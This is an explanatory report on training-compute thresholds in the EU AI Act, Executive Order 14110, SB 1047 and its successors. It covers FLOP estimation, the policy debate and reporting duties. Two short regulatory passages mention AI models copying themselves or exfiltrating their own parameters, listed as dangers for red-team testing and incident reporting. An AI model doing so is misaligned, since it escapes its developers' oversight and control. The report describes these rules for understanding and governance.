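# Training-compute thresholds in AI law: the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047

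## How training compute is counted and why lawmakers chose it

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations. Using more than that number to train an AI model triggers a legal consequence, usually a duty for the developer to report the model to a government or test it for dangers. Three texts made these thresholds familiar. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its threshold to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If such a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes, unless the provider shows otherwise, that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses "systemic risk", a large-scale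 risk specific to models of that class. California's Senate Bill 1047 set a threshold of more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the European threshold is the only one of the three in force.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

The thresholds are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. A language model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares its predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this many millions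 of times. Training compute is the total number of operations in this process.

FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week and would need about a thousand years to reach the EU threshold, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The two units are easy to confuse, and the American order used both because it also set a reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain speed.

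### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers and outside analysts estimate training compute with one of two formulas. The first works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6PD

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on the parameters and on the intermediate values inside the network. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds 4. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, P should count only the parameters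 used for each token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13), or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times the European threshold and well under half of the American one.

The other formula works from the hardware:

C = N·L·H·U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2×10^15 FLOP/s, performs 8×10^18 operations a second at 40 percent utilisation. It passes 10^25 operations after about two weeks and reaches 10^26 after nearly five months.

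The formulas use different records, which matters for enforcement. A developer can calculate 6PD before training begins, while a cloud company that rents out the chips can fill in most of the hardware formula without seeing the model or its data. Neither formula is an official standard. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that no standardised method existed, though they thought the exact choice unimportant while the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage of training on a broad body of data. They leave out test runs and later refinement, some of which the EU Act includes.

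In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training a model at the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. His *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* assumed Nvidia's H100 chip, a low-precision number format called FP8, 40 percent utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, one chip does 2.88×10^18 useful operations an hour, so 10^26 takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69.4 million. Clark added 50 percent for bugs and cluster failures, which brought the estimates to $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. For the older A100, using different assumptions about price and efficiency, he estimated $119 million for 10^26 before any such allowance.

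These are 2024 prices for chip time alone, and the cost of an operation has fallen over the long run as chips have improved. The two thresholds looked very different to companies at the time, because very few had spent $100 million on one run, while many had spent more than $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

### From a 2023 white paper into law

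The number 10^26 appeared in the policy literature three months before the executive order. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous to public safety. Its two dozen authors came from universities and think tanks as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

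They wanted some rules to apply while a model was still in development, because dangerous abilities can emerge in training without anyone having predicted them. A developer would therefore have to know in advance whether a planned model fell under the rules. A definition based on what the finished model could do would come too late, so they looked to the data, algorithms and compute used in training.

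The paper proposed its figure tentatively. A footnote gives 10^26 FLOP as an amount that would perhaps exceed the compute used for any model up to then. An appendix on legal definitions uses the figure again, as an example of a threshold and as a possible level below which models could be exempt, but makes no definite recommendation. The authors thought that no broadly capable model yet had sufficiently dangerous abilities, but that the next generation might. The figure was roughly the upper limit of existing training runs, and nobody had measured whether models became dangerous at that level.

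Anderljung and colleagues also anticipated much of the later criticism in the appendix. Better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP, so models below the threshold would become more dangerous over time. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to new models' scores on standard tests. They also worried that a company could release a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it past that point, and they raised the possibility of minimal duties for open models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

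The executive order used 10^26 that October, with no formula for lowering it over time. Its drafters may have taken the figure from the paper, but 10^26 was also a natural round number for anyone who wanted to start just above existing models. The EU chose 10^25, a tenth of that. There was little research on such thresholds at the time. In their 2024 survey, Heim and Koessler cited only four earlier works that discussed governing AI through compute and suggested such thresholds, two of them from 2023.

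### Compute as a first filter

The technical case for using training compute rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss (the error in its predictions) to its size, data and compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes loss as falling along a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same proportion.

Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk because people can misuse them for more things and more people will rely on them. The links weaken with each step from compute to risk. Pistillo and colleagues point out that loss changes smoothly with compute but practical skills do not. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for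 capability and an even cruder one for risk.

Defenders of training-compute thresholds give practical reasons for them. Compute is a number that is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training, and a chip provider can check it afterwards without learning trade secrets. A threshold is fairly hard to evade, because with a given method, less compute generally means a weaker model. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Other measures track risk more closely, such as direct estimates of risk, tests of capability, or "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms. But all of them are harder to measure, and nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained.

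Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the threshold should have a limited role. Crossing it should bring the model to the regulator's attention and oblige the company to investigate the risks. The safeguards required should then depend on the results of that investigation, and any precautions imposed at the outset should be removable if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues reach nearly the same position and add that the law needs a way to update the threshold. The argument for the threshold is comparative, so a few harmless models above it or a few dangerous ones below it do not refute the argument unless another measure would have sorted models better at the same early date.

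### The objection that the proxy is unstable

Sara Hooker, of the research lab Cohere For AI, published the best-known objection in 2024. She questioned whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk, and argued that thresholds may quickly become obsolete because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Hooker was also a listed contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, though contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of the thresholds, which was to serve as an initial filter that could tolerate errors unacceptable in a final judgment. They accepted that algorithms improve, but expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

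The dispute is therefore largely about how fast algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, would take 10^25, the European one, about two and a half years later, which is a short time for legislation though not for engineering.

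*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that many algorithmic improvements help little at small scale and much more in very large training runs. Where that holds, it helps regulators, because an efficiency figure measured on the largest models overstates what a small developer gains, and dangerous capabilities become achievable below the thresholds more slowly than a nine-month doubling in efficiency would imply.

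Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic process rewards its successes, has done more to weaken the 2024 defence. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning typically used about 1 percent as much, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even then, much of a model's capability could come from stages that added little to the compute total.

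OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and o3, a "reasoning" model from 2025 that works through a problem at length before answering, had about the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A rule based only on pretraining would probably have treated the two models alike.

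Some of the gain also comes from computing done after training. A reasoning model performs more operations on each question it answers, and training thresholds do not count those operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability at around the time reasoning models appeared. It could not cleanly separate the causes, because companies had increased both reinforcement learning and the computing used per answer within the same few months. The fourth measure, based on a set of coding tasks that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such restricted conditions.

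### The pretraining record of November 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own repositories that the models had not seen. For years, outsiders had only been able to guess how far OpenAI's pretraining had advanced. Each figure is a log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

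Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token grew by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 17 percent a year after it. Under a power law, by contrast, each year's fall in loss should be a little smaller than the last if compute grows at a steady rate.

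How bad this is for compute thresholds depends on the cause. If OpenAI used far more compute in 2026, its models moved further above every legal threshold, and the thresholds worked as intended. If the improvement came mostly from better methods, a given number of FLOP now produces a much stronger model than it did when lawmakers chose their figures. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation that combines both causes. OpenAI, on this account, had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and idle computing capacity at once. The published chart doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which a regulator would also need.

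Evidence from the earlier period also poses a problem for the thresholds. In the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. The measurements are open to doubt because there were few test data and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period. Still, the conclusion fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, and on this point the evidence supports Hooker's warning better than the advice to count pretraining alone.

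It is less clear that another measure would work better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released OpenAI's data, proposed perplexity as a common measure for safety standards across companies. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking personally, thought it a clear improvement on compute alone, because so much recent progress seems to come from efficiency. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that perplexity also leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and would give them time to find better training methods. Perplexity scores also vary with the test data and how a company splits text into tokens, so they are hard to compare between companies.

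Capability tests, which Heim and Koessler expected to take over after the first filter, also have problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A FLOP estimate is cruder than either alternative, but a company can produce one before training begins.

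## The American 10^26 tests: Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

President Biden's executive order used 10^26 operations as a temporary threshold. In section 4.2(b) (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies would have to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because this wording covers integer arithmetic as well as FLOP, a developer could not get under the limit by switching from one to the other. An operation on 8-bit numbers also counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, though it takes much less time and energy.

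The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It used the operation count as a proxy for that description.

### The biological trigger and the cluster test

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data (strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins), the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. The order contains no explanation for the lower number. It was probably chosen because help with making biological weapons was one of the dangers listed in the order, and specialised biological models need so much less compute than general language models that a limit of 10^26 would have missed them all. On Clark's 2024 assumptions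 about chips and prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

The order had a separate test for computing clusters, which applied whether or not anyone used the cluster to train a reportable model. Owners had to report a cluster if its machines stood in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. That speed is the combined peak of 50,000 chips rated at 2×10^15 FLOP/s each. Running flat out, such a cluster would reach the general model threshold in

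10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. At 40 percent utilisation the same run would take 29 days. The biological trigger would take less than 17 minutes at full speed.

The two tests overlapped only partly. A company with a tenth of the cluster threshold's capacity could reach 10^26 operations in about four months at full speed, and would then have had to report only the model. A cloud company with a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power even if the company trained no models itself.

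### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence. Companies developing reportable models, or showing that they intended to, had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected training from attack, who held the models' weights (the trained parameters), and how they guarded those weights.

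The last main item was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2(a) required companies to disclose this information but not to seek permission to train or release a model, and a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

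Section 4.2(c) of the order used 10^26 again, under different emergency powers. It told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Here, a model met the interim test only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and on a cluster that met the 10^20 test.

### The proposed rule and the revocation

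On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Anyone who planned to carry out a training run above 10^26 operations, or to acquire a large computing cluster, within six months would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, to be answered within 30 days. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

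The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold but clarified how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as in the formula C ≈ 6PD. For clusters, the bureau raised the required network speed to more than 300 gigabits per second but dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It also excluded speed gains from "sparsity", a chip feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and lets manufacturers advertise a higher peak speed. Biological models would have had a separate survey, with the threshold still at 10^23.

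The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, and noted that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The system was designed to monitor the next generation of models, but President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 (White House, 2025) on January 20, 2025, before that generation had fully arrived. Commerce had not issued a final rule, so quarterly reporting never started, and the order's own reporting duties and interim thresholds lapsed. A later president could still use the Defense Production Act to demand similar reports.

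No publicly known model had crossed 10^26 by that date. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its records estimated to exceed it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Because training comes before release and Grok-3 appeared only weeks after the revocation, xAI may well have passed 10^26 while the order was still in force. The government treated companies' reports as confidential, so it isn't publicly known whether it received any about models of that size.

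### From a performance test to a $100 million test

California's SB 1047 began with the same compute threshold as Executive Order 14110. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March version defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. To keep the threshold from going out of date, the definition also included any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. It did not include a cost test.

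By late spring, the bill used a comparison with the performance of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have kept the threshold at one level of capability as algorithms improved. But the test was odd, because no known model had used that much compute in 2024, so there were no benchmark scores to compare with. It would also have covered smaller companies as the cost of matching 2024 performance fell.

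The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. On June 5 an amendment in the Assembly removed the performance test and added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million; the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows the old and new wording together. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that Wiener had announced the change at a town hall meeting, where he said, "We're not looking to cover startups." Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the change made it obvious that only a handful of big companies would be covered. He wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that it also made the bill slightly more complex, because a developer near the threshold would now need to know the market cost of compute.

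AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text, which required developers to reasonably assess that cost using the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training. A company that owned its chips would therefore have used the rental price, not what it had paid for them. Salaries and data did not count. The June version had referred to prices "at the time of training", and the new wording meant that a price change during a run could not bring a model under the law. From 2026, the $100 million would have risen each year with inflation.

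The cost condition could easily have become the stricter of the two, which would have made the bill's effective threshold depend on chip prices. On Clark's H100 estimate of $69.4 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could have gone up to about 1.44×10^26 before the bill applied. If the price of chip time halved, that limit would have doubled to 2.9×10^26. On his higher estimate for the A100, the operation count would have been the stricter condition.

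### Who could change the numbers

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an amendment letting a state body change the operation threshold starting in 2027. The committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) explains why the threshold might need to rise or fall. The best models at the time used about 10^25 operations, and the committee thought it unlikely, though possible, that GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe. Better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model dangerous. Alternatively, 10^26 models might prove harmless, and testing them all would overwhelm the regulator once models a thousand times larger existed.

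The final bill gave this job to the Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch. It required the agency to issue new compute thresholds by January 1, 2027 and every year after, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency had missed the first deadline, 10^26 would have stayed in place. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models found reasonably likely to cause serious harm, as well as similar federal thresholds and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers.

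The agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold. The committee presented this as a limit on the regulator's discretion, and conceded that the Legislature might have to step in if dangerous models became cheaper than that. A model had to meet both conditions, so once $100 million bought more than 10^26 operations, lowering the operation count would not have covered any more models. On Clark's H100 figures, $100 million already bought more than that in 2024. In practice, the agency could have loosened the test by raising the count, but it had very little power to tighten it. If a 10^25 model had proved dangerous, for example, the agency could have lowered the count to 10^25, and a $10 million training run would still have been exempt.

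### What a covered model's developer had to do

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than the federal order did. Before training began, developers would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. They would also have had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and send a copy to California's Attorney General.

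SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess, before releasing the model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required the developer to take reasonable care to install safeguards, and barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents.

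The Attorney General could sue developers who violated the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained on $100 million of compute, those penalties would be at most $10 million and $30 million. The bill also required operators of computing clusters, which it defined with the same 10^20 figure as the federal order, to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model.

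The tests for dangerous abilities came after the threshold, as Heim and Koessler had recommended for compute thresholds in general. But some heavy duties applied before a model could be tested, so a developer whose model later proved harmless would still have needed the protocol, the shutdown capability and the annual audit.

### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, 2024, Newsom objected to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems. Newsom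 agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Wiener replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the criticisms were inconsistent, since they faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and pointed out that companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Mowshowitz wrote in his annotations of the veto message that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

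Before the veto, supporters had already answered the objection about how models are used. At Wiener's town hall, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the harms were already illegal, but that this would not stop a terrorist group with a powerful model. He also said the safeguards were proportional to the risks a company found. On this view, the governor had mistaken a first filter based on size for a finding that a model was dangerous.

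Newsom's point about specialised models was a good one, and the federal order had already addressed it for biological models with a lower trigger of 10^23. SB 1047 had no such trigger, and its $100 million condition would have excluded nearly all biological models. Legislators could have filled this gap, but only by covering more developers, and Newsom was also worried about burdening innovation. His argument about use is harder to turn into a rule for training, because the developer of a general model does not know in advance everything customers will do with it. In his veto message, he proposed no other test that a company could apply before training began.

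### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Congress

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the training-cost threshold with one based on the company's annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of SB 53, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Those that exceed only the compute threshold have lighter disclosure duties. The law took effect in January 2026.

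Revenue is easier to check than the notional price of a training run and does not shift with the chip market, but it is a worse guide to what a company can build. A new laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and almost no sales could train one of the largest models in the world and still escape SB 53's full duties, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it. This gap matters less under SB 53 because the law mostly requires disclosure and does not exempt such a laboratory altogether.

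New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test much like SB 1047's, combining 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act keeps the 10^26 threshold and, like California's, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. In Congress, a 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, reportedly uses 10^26 too.

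In 2023, every known model was below 10^26 operations. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 estimate ranged from 10 to 80, depending on investment and how many companies stayed near the frontier. As more developers cross the threshold, the revenue test increasingly determines which of them face the full duties.

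## The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption of systemic risk

The European threshold differs from the American one in legal effect as well as size. Under Executive Order 14110, a company that passed 10^26 operations only had to report. Under the AI Act, passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The provider can try to disprove this. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

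### The negotiations of late 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one later (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). By the autumn of 2023, the Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted a tiered system with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, as negotiators then called large general models. The talks stalled on November 10, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of such models (Bareis, 2023). In *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, Kohn and van Neerven (2023) attribute the resistance to a wish to spare domestic AI companies.

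France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct to binding rules. Another option was to leave the subject to later secondary legislation. Mangin reports in *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said on November 15 that this might break the deadlock but that he did not want to delegate the matter. Spain kept the tiers and revised its compromise for a meeting of ambassadors on December 1, but still lacked the three governments' support.

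The deal negotiators reached on December 8 created the category of systemic risk. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the category followed proposals from the Commission and the Spanish presidency and borrowed from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so lawmakers already had a model for tying "systemic" duties to a number. Earlier drafts had included the 10^25 figure, but Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* noted that the criteria were still unclear after the deal.

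The first complaint was that the threshold was too high. In a statement dated December 9, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected that only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. The EU threshold was therefore just below the training compute of the best models on the market, while the American threshold was higher than any of them had reached.

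### The separate 10^23 indicator

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold for treating a model as general-purpose at all. Its training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and it must be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, a model of that size reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

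The 10^23 FLOP threshold is an indicator in non-binding guidelines, with exceptions in both directions. A model built only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The American trigger for biological models is also 10^23, but it serves a different purpose. A model that produces only protein sequences would normally fail the Commission's test however much compute went into it, and so could not enter the systemic-risk class, which includes only general-purpose models.

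Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model is classed as posing systemic risk.

### From the estimate to the duties

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. This total can include more than the first training run.

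In its guidelines, the Commission expects the provider to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins. The reasoning comes from the Act's preamble: large runs take planning, and a company that has reserved the chips can work out whether it will cross the line. Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. Its estimate for pretraining is

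6 × (2×10^11) × (1.2×10^13) = 1.44×10^25 FLOP.

Article 52 then requires the company to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notification may therefore be due months before the model exists. The notice must give the compute estimate to two significant figures, here 1.4×10^25, and explain the method and any approximations.

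A provider that estimates its model's training compute at below 10^25 FLOP must keep adding any later training that counts towards the total. If it plans to use 9×10^24 FLOP and later adds another 2×10^24 of such training, the model then exceeds the threshold and the provider must notify the Commission. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pretraining starts, including changes after release, as part of the same model's life.

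Article 55 adds four main duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-team tests, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it against attack. The Commission counts theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, as well as a model copying its own parameters out. Providers must continue to assess and reduce risks for as long as the model is in use.

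Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that the EU authorities have assessed as adequate. A provider that does not must explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code, and may receive more requests for information and access.

### Contesting the presumption

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The obvious argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider must supply the evidence and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises including details of the model's design, data and training methods. It then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25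 FLOP.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, though the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. The provider has the right to see a draft of a rejection and respond before it is final.

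A provider cannot get a highly capable model exempted from the systemic-risk class by pointing to safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. If safeguards were grounds for exemption, a provider that had them could escape the duty to maintain them. The safeguards can still count towards compliance with Article 55.

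The presumption should become easier to rebut as the field advances. The Commission says in its guidelines that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, because the most advanced models keep improving. A model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023. A model trained with the same compute in 2026 may be far behind the leaders, and its provider would have a good argument for removing it from the systemic-risk class. But the provider has to make that argument separately for each model and meet all the obligations in the meantime.

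### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The model's provider takes on the Article 55 duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. Six months after the decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since then.

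The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold partly meets Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a smaller model might be just as dangerous. But it covers only general-purpose models, and it works only if the Commission finds out about the model, since only companies above the threshold must come forward.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until its full powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request for information is punishable on its own and that the powers apply to any company offering a model in the EU, wherever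 it is based.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A young laboratory with a turnover of €20 million could in principle be fined €15 million, three quarters of its annual turnover.

Companies that released a model in the EU before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines. The delay covers older models such as GPT-4, but not the leading companies' 2026 models.

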